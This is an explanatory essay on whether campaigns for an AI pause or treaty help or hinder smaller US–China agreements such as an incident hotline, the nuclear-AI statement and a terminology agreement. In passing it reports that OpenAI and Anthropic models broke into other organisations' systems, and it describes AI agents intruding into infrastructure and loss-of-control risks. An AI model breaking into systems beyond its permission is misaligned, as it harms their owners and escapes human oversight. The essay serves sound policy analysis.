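# Do demands for an AI treaty or pause help or hinder smaller US–China agreements?

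## The large proposals and the small measures

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, most of which come from companies in the United States and China. Some campaigners and researchers want governments to halt its development by treaty. The two governments have discussed much smaller steps, such as a channel for warning each other of serious AI accidents. People who favour both efforts disagree about whether demands for a treaty make these smaller steps more or less likely.

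A maximal ask is a demand for a binding halt, ban or treaty regime on frontier AI, well beyond what either government has offered. A modest measure is a limited step that needs little verification, such as an incident channel, a joint statement or an agreed set of terms. One view is that maximal asks help modest measures, since a hotline looks moderate next to a ban. The opposing view is that they take up scarce diplomatic attention and feed a suspicion in Beijing that talk of AI safety is a way to hold China back.

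### Four maximal asks

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants every member state of the United Nations to sign a treaty that pauses the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A system counts as more powerful if it has more than 10^12 parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), if its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, basic arithmetic steps), or if its developers can expect it to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would have to approve deployments, as well as new training runs above a much smaller size, which the group suggests setting at a billion parameters. Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 could resume only once their safety was guaranteed, which PauseAI accepts may never happen. Its proposed ways to detect violations include chip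 tracking, energy monitoring, inspections of data centres and chip factories, and rewards for whistleblowers.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is much shorter. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The institute, a non-profit, released the statement on 22 October 2025 with signatories including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By July 2026 it had more than 71,000 signatures. The statement has no list of countries, verification method or procedure for deciding when either condition is met.

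The most detailed legal draft came a month later, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligence. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of PauseAI's threshold, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would exceed MIRI's compute limit but not PauseAI's.

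The draft also forbids anyone to run a cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. The two limits work together because the largest legal unmonitored cluster, performing at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, would need about a week at full speed for a run of 10^22 FLOP and about two years for one of 10^24. Better algorithms would erode this protection. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year, which would leave it at a twenty-seventh after three years. They would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, and check compliance through interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and auditors from the two powers.

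An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. It could order a challenge inspection of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours. Because the council needs consensus, either country could block an inspection on its own soil, and the draft relies heavily on each side's intelligence services as a second check. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. The draft permits sanctions, then sabotage, and military strikes as a last resort against a state that kept pursuing superintelligence. The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they include a staged path that starts with smaller steps.

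In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that it recommends rather than predicts. Plan A proposes a treaty regime but no lasting halt to AI development. The United States and China would forbid rapid "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems take over AI research and capabilities jump within months. They would then raise a shared ceiling on capabilities, and superintelligence would arrive in 2040 instead of 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, set out further terms in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Companies would publish their research methods, each country would regulate its own firms, and every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain would eventually join.

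Verification in Plan A begins with the chips. Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side can audit. If the deal collapsed, each side would lose the computing power it had built under the deal, either because its rival held kill switches or because the computing power was in a third country within the rival's reach (the Americans would build in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada).

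Alexander gives three reasons against a much longer stop: arms control treaties tend to break down within decades, the hidden 1.5% of chips could eventually support a dangerous secret project, and training gets cheaper every year. MIRI's researchers would accept those risks, because they doubt that anyone can solve the safety problem on a schedule. The large proposals therefore differ in substance, and there is no reason to assume that they all affect the prospects for a hotline in the same way. A petition that names no country, for example, presents a Chinese official with a very different demand from a treaty that puts foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres.

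### Three modest measures

An incident channel is an agreed line that two governments use to warn each other of serious AI accidents or attacks. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set one up, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the article, describes the kind of case it is for, in which AI agents get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and neither government has a clear way to assure the other that no deliberate attack is under way.

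A government that uses the line must admit that something went wrong and reveal enough about it to make its reassurance credible. What should trigger a call is an open question. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo suggests an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal, described in IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*, also covers loss of control over an autonomous system. An article in Lawfare argues for including military systems.

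Most of the burden of setting up the line is domestic. Triolo points out that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report incidents, and then a common threshold for sharing those reports with each other. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, find that neither government currently receives the company data that the line would carry. No US federal law specifically requires AI firms to report safety incidents, and in China several ministries and agencies share the oversight. Companies also have reputations to protect, and Chan told AFP that Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation" (Khaleej Times, *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety*, 2026). The line would not prevent accidents or let either government check what the other tells it, and either government could still choose not to report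 an incident.

The nuclear-AI statement requires less. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither side had to disclose anything about its arsenal or command systems, and the Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024) noted that the statement is not binding. It still took more than a year to negotiate, according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, partly because talks with Washington on this subject would distance China from Russia. The statement provides no way to check whether either military keeps to it. It also does not rule out AI that filters warnings or recommends options to the human who decides.

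A terminology agreement would define terms such as "AI incident" or "loss of control" in both languages, without obliging anyone to act. It would take experts' time and remove some useful vagueness, since after accepting a definition, a government would find it harder to argue that an event falls outside it. The two sides would have to reveal which events they consider serious, but no technical secrets.

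The US and China do not yet have a common vocabulary for AI. The closest they have come is a reported understanding between Trump and Xi to call AI "super intelligence", described in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). They did not define the term, and China's foreign ministry continued to write "AI" in its own account. A common vocabulary could remove much confusion, because people use the term in different ways. For the signatories of the 2025 statement, superintelligence is a future system that outperforms people at nearly everything. In MIRI's draft, it means an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The White House currently uses it to mean AI in general, and under that definition a "ban on superintelligence" would abolish the whole industry.

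| Proposal | Obligation | Verification | Reversibility | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's treaty | No training beyond GPT-4 level without a guarantee of safety | International agency, chip tracking, inspections | Training resumes if safety is certain; no exit terms | All UN member states |
| Future of Life Institute's statement | No development of superintelligence | None specified | Ends with scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not specified |
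| Draft by Scher and colleagues | No training above 10^24 FLOP; limits on research | Monitored chip clusters, challenge inspections, intelligence services | 12 months' notice; a leaver first gives up its large clusters | United States and China, then nearly all states |
| Plan A of the AI Futures Project | No rapid intelligence explosion; open research; common capability ceiling | Joint chip control, mutual audits | Both sides lose computing power built after the deal | United States and China, then other AI and chip powers |
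| Incident channel | Warn the other side of serious incidents | None needed; firms report at home | Either side can stop answering | United States and China |
| Nuclear-AI statement | Keep humans in control of nuclear use | None | Either side can drop it | United States and China |
| Terminology agreement | Use common definitions | None | Either side can return to its own usage | United States and China |

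### Chips, containment and the limits of the sayable

All three detailed maximal proposals depend on control of chips, which are already the most contentious issue between the two countries. US export controls limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. PauseAI would track chips, MIRI's draft would use export controls against countries outside the agreement, and Plan A would have Washington share control of chip supply with Beijing. Negotiators could hardly discuss any of these measures without reopening the chip dispute, which had worsened by November 2026. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports new American curbs and a Chinese threat of countermeasures just before the two leaders met. An incident channel does not depend on chip controls. When US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials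 in September, the two sides kept chip controls out of it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

In Chinese usage, containment means a US effort to hold back China's rise, including its technology. A halt that froze the two countries' current ranking could easily look like containment. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Beijing would see a deal preserving a decisive American lead as "technologically enforced containment", and that Washington would balk at one that let China catch up, as Plan A does. He is guessing at Beijing's reaction from outside. MIRI's researchers list the loss of the US lead as a drawback of their draft, which suggests that not every halt would serve American advantage.

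The Overton window is the range of policies that officials can support in public without being dismissed. Trump has repeatedly rejected calls to deliberately slow American AI, yet he told CBS News in November 2026, "I don't mind guardrails." His officials can therefore support some safeguards, but not a halt. Those who think demands for a treaty or pause help are betting that a loud demand for a policy outside the window will widen it, or make the policies already inside it look safer.

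The opposite danger is crowding out, where one proposal makes another less likely to be adopted by taking time, support or credibility away from it. Time is the simplest case, because officials who spend a meeting debating whether to discuss a treaty can't use it to decide who answers the hotline. The effect on credibility is subtler. If a minister comes to associate all AI safety talks with a halt, an official who proposes a hotline must first explain that it is not a step towards a halt.

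Some of this work can happen away from ministers. Track II talks are unofficial meetings between experts from two countries, who have no power to commit their governments. In Track 1.5 talks, officials also take part. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends bringing more scientists and technical experts into both. Such meetings are well suited to working out definitions and discussing ideas that no government wants to endorse, so participants can consider a treaty or pause without making it any government's official position.

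### Three questions that people run together

Whether a treaty is a good idea depends on how dangerous frontier AI is and on what would be lost by halting its development. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies a treaty. Alexander also takes the danger seriously but worries that a long delay has other dangers.

Plan A estimates a 5–20% chance that something like its own proposal will happen. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

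Whether demands for a treaty help or hinder smaller measures is a question about cause and effect, separate from whether a treaty is wise or achievable. Even if a treaty is wise but out of reach, the campaign for it could make a hotline easier or harder to agree on. So Chan's forecast does not show that campaigners damage the hotline's prospects, nor does the risk of extinction show that they do not.

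A maximal ask helps a modest measure if Washington and Beijing are more likely to adopt the measure by a given date when the ask is prominent than when it is not, all else being equal. The effect may vary from one measure to another. A dispute over chips would do little harm to a terminology agreement, while a channel that needs new reporting laws faces more political obstacles. The effect may also depend on who is asking. All four maximal asks come from private organisations, and Beijing would have to treat the same text as a negotiating position if it came from the US government.

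Even if research clearly showed that demands for a treaty hinder smaller agreements, a campaigner would still have to decide whether to demand one. If a treaty would avert a catastrophe, a small increase in its chances could outweigh a somewhat lower chance of getting a hotline.

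## The case that bold proposals make small agreements easier

People who campaign for a pause or a treaty would not be satisfied with a hotline, but many of them believe their campaign makes a hotline more likely, even if the treaty never comes. They have five reasons, some better supported than others.

### The range of acceptable policy widens

Campaigners hope to widen the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable. If enough people argue in public for a pause, journalists begin to ask about it, a few politicians take a position, and the idea stops sounding absurd. Measures that were once at the edge of that range, such as talks with Beijing about AI accidents, are then well inside it.

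Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *Overton window shift amnesia* that this is already happening. When she began organising in 2023, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was nearly impossible and that talk of extinction was too weird for a mass movement. Three years later, she writes, Americans rank the danger of AI above abortion and guns as a political issue, and the former presidential candidate Mitt Romney has called extinction from AI the country's most urgent priority. The White House had also just used export controls to cut off access to Claude Fable, the AI company Anthropic's most advanced model, and Elmore counts this as a partial pause.

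Elmore also explains that such shifts tend to last because people judge their own views against the culture around them. When the culture changes, their views change with it, and they forget that they ever thought otherwise. She remembers that almost none of the older adults around her supported gay marriage in 2000, and she doubts that many of them remember opposing it.

Her examples show that opinion changed quickly, but not that campaigners caused the change. AI systems became far more capable over the same three years, which could have alarmed politicians even without PauseAI. Romney had already written an AI safety bill in 2024, and the White House cut off Claude Fable in response to a particular model.

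### A hotline looks moderate beside a ban

Bold proposals could help a small measure by making it look moderate, even if nobody changed their mind about a pause. An official who would once have thought a hotline with Beijing politically risky may feel safer proposing it when campaigners are demanding foreign inspectors in American data centres. In a discussion of the online essay *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, one commenter described PauseAI as an "outrider" for people who seek strict regulation. Another objected that an indefinite pause was itself a moderate, centrist position.

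That disagreement matters because contrast only works on people who find a pause extreme. The more ordinary Elmore makes a pause sound, the less moderate a hotline will look beside it. A campaign can still benefit from both effects if it reaches different audiences, for instance by winning over voters while still alarming Treasury officials.

Refusing a large demand can also lead an official to look for something smaller to offer. On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause because "the Chinese won't pause", as the think tank Center for American Progress reported in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). That same month he proposed the AI alert system to Chinese officials. Dave Friedman thinks Plan A is politically unworkable, but he lists crisis hotlines and reciprocal notifications among the forms of cooperation that could work. Both men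 may have favoured these measures anyway. Experiments on anchoring (the pull of a first demand on later judgements) and on the radical flank effect (how radicals change support for moderates) test this idea more directly.

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks small measures can also suffer when their supporters don't mention the large danger that motivates them. His example in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) is SB 1047, a California bill that, by his account, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction, but they weren't. The legislature passed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. One drafter concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that politicians had not understood its purpose. Senator Ted Cruz warned that regulation would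 put America behind China, and J. D. Vance warned that it would entrench the big technology companies, but neither was talking about extinction. Soares also thinks people look "fishy" when they believe that everyone may die but ask only for annual reports.

Soares admits that the episode fits his friend's reading as well as his own. He also says that, as far as he remembers, he expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public debate. His advice about SB 1047 therefore only weakly supports the idea that bold language gets modest measures adopted.

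### Worried officials learn that they are not alone

Some officials may already be worried about AI but keep quiet because they think their colleagues would find it strange. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains in *Preference Falsification* (2025) that it is one reason large social movements are so hard to predict. When people hide what they think, nobody knows how much support a change already has. Sunstein argues in *Unleashed* (2018) that when a norm that kept people quiet weakens, they begin to say what they had believed all along, although a new norm can also give them preferences they never had. His earlier *Social Norms and Social Roles* (1996) introduced the term "norm entrepreneurs" for people who set out to change norms.

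The process can depend on very small differences. Suppose ten officials privately favour an incident channel with China. One will say so unprompted, a second will speak once one other person has, a third once two others have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first official speaks and the rest follow. Now suppose the second official wants to hear two people first. The first official speaks and nobody follows, even though all ten still favour the channel. A campaigner who speaks up would be the second person to speak and restart the chain, provided the officials count a campaigner as one of their own. 80,000 Hours' *Cass Sunstein on how social change happens* describes how Sunstein uses such thresholds, along with preference falsification and the tendency of like-minded groups to become more extreme, to explain why change is often so abrupt.

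Soares has seen something like this in Washington. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds about AI. Their boldest statements were warnings such as that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence could begin to wipe out humanity in as little as three years. Soares also sought endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but as of June 2025 none would endorse it in public.

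This is good evidence that some officials hide their concern, but weaker evidence that bold advocates can get them to voice it publicly, since the members of Congress were still silent after reading one of the bluntest books on the subject. Soares acknowledges that his evidence is partly filtered, and he cannot share all the details of such dinners.

Gabriel Alfour, who devised the campaign group ControlAI's lobbying strategy, thinks most lawmakers are uninformed rather than afraid to speak. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), he writes that experts had warned the group that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction and binding regulation. ControlAI raised both anyway, and in little more than a year it briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, 112 of whom supported its campaign by February 2026. Alfour also credits the campaign with two House of Lords debates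 in January 2026, on extinction risk and on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence.

A critic who went through the list counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons. The others sat in the Lords or in the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish assemblies. He checked five of the 35 at random and found that only one had spoken publicly about superintelligence. The signatures do disprove the prediction that politicians would refuse to hear about the subject, and a public list of names could reassure a worried lawmaker who has not signed. But signing requires little of a lawmaker, and none of these lawmakers negotiates with Washington or Beijing.

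### A plan is ready when leaders want one

In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready will shape what follows. The AI Futures Project released Plan A with that in mind. Scher and colleagues likewise want measures prepared for when world leaders mobilise. After an AI disaster, leaders might have only days to agree on a response, so they would probably use whatever their advisers had already drafted.

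Leaders who found the full plan too ambitious could still take parts of it, but the detail in these plans is mostly about the ambitious parts. MIRI's draft explains how to find hidden chips by satellite, power use, sales records and sting operations, but its list of measures for immediate use has only one line on AI hotlines. That line doesn't specify which accidents should trigger a call or who should answer. A diplomat who needed a hotline agreement within a week would get more help from a short technical paper on hotlines than from either plan.

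The events of summer 2026 came close to the kind of crisis these researchers have in mind. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The agreement that followed in September was for an incident channel, a type of proposal much older than Plan A.

### The large plan contains the small steps

A treaty would take years to build, and the early work could consist of modest measures such as a hotline, so people who want the treaty would have a reason to support those measures too. MIRI's draft has the clearest version of such a path, in six stages, although Scher and colleagues call it a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

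The first stage opens with a joint declaration in which the American and Chinese leaders would rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems, hospitals or elections. Scher and colleagues present this promise as an extension of the 2024 nuclear-AI statement. The two governments would also share information about AI developments, track chips, make limited declarations of what they found, and begin research on verification. The joint declaration is modest in that it needs no inspectors, but it goes further than the nuclear-AI statement because both countries' cyber forces would have to give up an option they may value.

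In the second stage, senior AI and cybersecurity officials would get secure lines to each other, much like an incident channel. Governments would also issue joint declarations defining safe AI development, which would take some of the same work as a terminology agreement. Other steps at this stage are less modest. Washington and Beijing would notify each other before large training runs and deployments. Once a year, they would also confidentially disclose the purpose and capabilities of their most consequential systems, and the location and capacity of the data centres. The algorithms and trained models would stay secret, but a list of data centres is still militarily useful.

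The modest measures end with the third stage, when the two countries would negotiate the ban on large training runs and test ways to check how each side uses its chips. The full agreement would take effect in the fourth stage. In the fifth, the world would use the time to work on alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) and on the economic and political problems of superintelligence. The sixth stage is the safe introduction of superintelligence.

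Scher and colleagues expect each stage to reinforce the next, as in a ratchet, where each small gain is hard to reverse and makes the next one easier. Their path shows that a hotline and a treaty are compatible, but not that demanding the treaty makes the hotline more likely, because diplomats were already working on some of these steps. Biden and Xi agreed on the nuclear-AI statement a year before MIRI published its draft. Describing a hotline as the second stage of a ban also gives opponents of the ban a reason to oppose the hotline.

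Plan A's near-term steps are mostly domestic. The summary of Daniel Kokotajlo's interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) includes a wish list for people working on policy now: chip tracking, whistleblower protection, more AI expertise in government, and limits on the share of their computing power that companies use for research (perhaps 20%, with the rest serving customers). The list includes none of the three modest US–China measures. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Later stages of his plan, though, would depend heavily on communication between the two governments. He compares this to the US–Soviet alliance in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact while the two powers continued to spy on each other.

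The Center for American Progress would bring the large subject into a small negotiation. Writing before the talks planned for September 2026, it did not expect a treaty. It wanted American officials to brief the Chinese on the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, then ask directly whether Beijing was open to slowing AI development. It proposed five results for the talks:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
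- a narrow definition of the "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down;
- a working group on the pace of development, with a date for its next meeting;
- a joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public;
- a statement by the two presidents on the risk of losing control of AI.

Nothing on the list requires an inspection, so the two sides could adopt all five items and still disagree about a slowdown. The definition of "genuine security threat" best shows how the large and small aims could work together. The phrase came from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which wanted to separate such threats from ordinary technological competition. If the two sides agreed on its meaning, they would have both a terminology agreement and the trigger for a later slowdown.

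### The letters of 2023

People who argue that bold advocacy pays off most often cite the open letter that the Future of Life Institute published on 22 March 2023, about a week after the release of GPT-4. It asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. A YouGov poll the following week found that 58–61% of American adults supported a pause, depending on the wording, and the research group Rethink Priorities got 51% when it repeated the poll. No leading laboratory announced a pause, but on 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of experts in signing a one-sentence statement that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

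Governments acted that autumn. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. Two days later, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration recognising the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes to test advanced models.

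These events fit several of the proposed mechanisms. The March letter got people talking about a pause, which made a reporting rule look mild by comparison. The May statement let scientists and executives see how many of their peers shared their fears.

But the order of events does not show that the letters caused the measures. ChatGPT's sudden popularity over the winter, together with GPT-4, could have prompted both the campaigners and the governments to act. Washington had also started earlier, with the White House publishing a blueprint for an AI bill of rights in October 2022 and the government's standards agency releasing a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. The governments chose measures far milder than a pause, as contrast would predict, but they would also have done so if they had ignored the letter.

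The two texts also differed in that the March letter asked for a halt, though only a six-month and initially voluntary one, while the May statement asked for no particular policy. If the statement was what moved governments, their response shows that warnings from respected people help, but it gives little support to demands for a pause. Records of how officials decided on the executive order and the summit could settle this better than the timing of events can.

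Only some of the measures have lasted. Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, while its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute, continues to test advanced models. The summits also continued, but the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at Paris in February 2025. Washington later returned to oversight in a different form. By September 2026, the Center for American Progress was describing the Trump administration's unpublished rules for frontier models as a de facto licensing system. The executive order that followed the letters therefore lasted less than 15 months, and an administration that rejects a pause replaced it.

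### The cost of a badly designed pause

Some supporters of a slowdown warn that a bad one could be worse than none. One member of the Plan A team argues that a pause that came too early, or that governments ran badly, could use up the political will for a better one, waste a lead over less careful rivals, and leave more chips in the world for a faster race afterwards. He roughly estimates humanity's chance of a great future at 95% after ten years of a well-run Plan A, 50% after ten years of a crude limit on computing power, and 20% with no slowdown. He still thinks a crude slowdown would probably be better than nothing.

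These warnings are about pauses that governments adopt. A demand that governments reject would carry fewer of these risks, but it could still damage small measures if the idea became partisan. Pause campaigners have worried about this since 2023. They feared that if Trump adopted "Pause AI" as a slogan, his opponents would immediately turn against it, and anyone who wanted to regulate AI at all would seem to be on his side.

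## The case that bold proposals get in the way of small agreements

The worry that "Pause AI" might become a partisan slogan is part of a larger case against bold proposals. Former diplomats, think-tank researchers and some AI safety advocates each make parts of this case, and several of them would welcome stronger limits on AI one day. Between them, they argue that demanding a treaty now uses up officials' time, makes AI safety look unserious, arouses suspicion in Beijing and delays measures that governments could adopt soon. These effects can occur separately. A petition, for example, may hurt its supporters' credibility in Washington without taking any time from negotiations.

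### Officials have few hours to spend on AI

Senior officials held only one hurried meeting, in Paris, to prepare for the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, according to Su Liuqiang of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. In the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), Su mentions the "limited bandwidth" of national leaders and suggests that each side appoint senior deputies to work only on the US–China relationship. AI competes for the leaders' time with tariffs, Taiwan, rare earths, fentanyl and Iran.

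Lower-level staff are also scarce. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has only a small staff to coordinate the many American agencies that want to be involved. Neither country has a single institution that can test frontier models, weigh the security risks and represent its government abroad.

Discussing a treaty could take time away from smaller agreements. Suppose the two governments can spend 12 hours a year negotiating on AI, and each modest measure takes 4 hours. They can finish three measures a year. If they spend 6 of those hours discussing a treaty, they have time to finish only one measure and get halfway through a second.

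The treaty item might also add time, for instance by making AI important enough for the presidents to order extra meetings. If the new total is T hours, the number of modest measures is (T − 6) ÷ 4, which exceeds 3 only when T exceeds 18. The treaty item therefore increases the number of modest measures only if it raises total hours by more than half. This threshold does not depend on how long each modest measure takes, because the extra hours only have to outnumber the hours spent on the treaty.

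The threshold falls if some of the work overlaps. If 2 of the 6 treaty hours went on definitions that a terminology agreement needs anyway, the total would only have to exceed 16. If only campaigners discuss the treaty and no government takes it up, it uses no negotiating hours.

Research on political agendas treats attention as scarce from day to day but changeable over years. In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) used records of congressional hearings, laws, budgets, media coverage and opinion polls since the Second World War to study how the US government chooses which problems to address. They argue that attention to one problem almost always leaves less room on the agenda for others, so a warning that would lead to action in a quiet year may get no response in a busy one. Governments can handle thousands of routine matters at once by dividing them among specialists,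 but major changes need the president, Congress or the courts, which can't take up everything at once.

Even so, Jones and Baumgartner found that the capacity of the American agenda rose and fell over the post-war decades, partly because politicians disagreed about how much government should do. Jones, Theriault and Whyman, in *The Great Broadening*, describe a vast expansion from the late 1950s through the 1970s, when the federal government moved into fields it had left to states, local governments and civil society.

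So the 12 hours could grow, and alarming proposals might help, since Jones and Baumgartner also find that attention follows emotion. But that change took decades, so a campaigner can't count on it happening before the next summit. An event prompted the revival of official AI talks in 2026. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) date the turning point to April, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software.

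A fight over a treaty could also make quieter measures contentious. *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress* (Lewallen, 2024) found that issues with more conflict over final decisions also had more separate views, which members attach to committee reports on bills. Lewallen is most confident of this in three policy areas, including international affairs and science and technology. A fight over an AI treaty could therefore spread to a bill requiring companies to report incidents, which an incident channel would need. But the link was short-lived, and Lewallen studied Congress rather than diplomacy.

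### An extreme proposal can discredit its neighbours

Trevor Levin argued in 2024, on a forum for people concerned with AI safety, that the image of an Overton window misleads campaigners. The window is the range of acceptable policies, and in theory an argument from outside it can make it narrower. Levin thinks the image makes this danger easy to forget, because people who try to open a real window don't close it by accident. He prefers the image of a poisoned well, in which a radical proposal makes its supporters, their allies and their more ordinary ideas all look unreasonable. He argued that busy policymakers judge unfamiliar ideas quickly, by the credibility of the people behind them and by whether experts agree.

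One of Levin's examples was Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in Time. Levin regularly heard people cite "bombing datacenters" as an obviously extreme idea. Sometimes this seemed to make a milder policy sound reasonable, but sometimes people took it as proof that AI safety advocates want crazy things or don't understand politics. He had no such complaint about the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction or Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, because neither called for a specific radical step.

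Akash, another forum member, replied that people make policymakers less receptive to other advocates by being ill-informed, rude or vague about what they want, not by holding radical beliefs. He had asked some 20 to 40 policymakers outside the AI safety world what annoyed them or wasted their time in meetings. None complained about ideas that were too radical. The closest complaint was about groups that don't understand why something can't happen, such as visitors who don't realise that their idea needs approval from one committee and funding controlled by another official. Akash found many policymakers curious about the more speculative dangers. He also pointed out that opponents of regulation have an interest in making almost any rule sound extreme.

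Levin accepted that radical ideas can be well informed, but thought they are harder to explain well and usually involve more complicated procedures. Amending the existing law on export controls is simple compared with creating an agency to license training runs. If he is right, complaints about impractical visitors are partly objections to how ambitious their proposals are.

Akash's conversations are useful evidence against the idea that officials stop listening as soon as someone mentions extinction, but they can't show much more. He asked an open question, and officials who didn't volunteer a complaint may still agree with it. Some may have been too polite to tell an AI safety advocate that such advocates are too radical. Officials who refuse to meet these advocates are probably missing from the sample, and what irritates people in meetings may differ from what makes them drop a policy.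 Levin's evidence also consists of remembered remarks, some of which support the other side, and he said he knew of little systematic evidence either way. A better test would present the same hotline proposal to two similar groups of officials and include a treaty demand for only one group.

### Suspicion in Beijing

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, calls Plan A "wide-eyed" and worries that China may see such a deal as a covert way to contain its rise. Arms control depends on transparency and restraint, which China is reluctant to offer. Kimmel adds that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity rather than negotiating limits while it is behind, and he expects it to do the same in AI.

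Such suspicion could harm even a hotline unrelated to containment if Chinese officials came to think that supporting it was politically risky.

Proposals for a treaty would also bring chips into the discussion. A similar mix of subjects hampered the two governments' first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Those talks made little progress even without a treaty to discuss, so keeping treaties off the agenda does not guarantee progress.

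Small demands can also cause suspicion. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see American pressure to restrict open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, as a backdoor way to hold it back. This is a much smaller request than a treaty, but it would mainly affect China, because nearly all Chinese models are open-source. A treaty with equal limits for both countries might cause less suspicion than a small demand aimed at one of them.

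### Small measures may wait for large ones

When governments negotiate several items as a package, they finish only when the slowest item is ready. A hotline that needs six months of work would be delayed for years if it were part of a treaty that took five years to negotiate. A government may also hold back an easy concession so that it has something to trade later.

A very ambitious agenda can even suit a government that does not want an agreement, because treaty negotiations would give it years of respectable discussion. Kimmel describes American critics who think Beijing benefits from long negotiations because nothing changes during them. He thinks both governments may have reasons to talk without acting, such as looking responsible or stalling binding rules.

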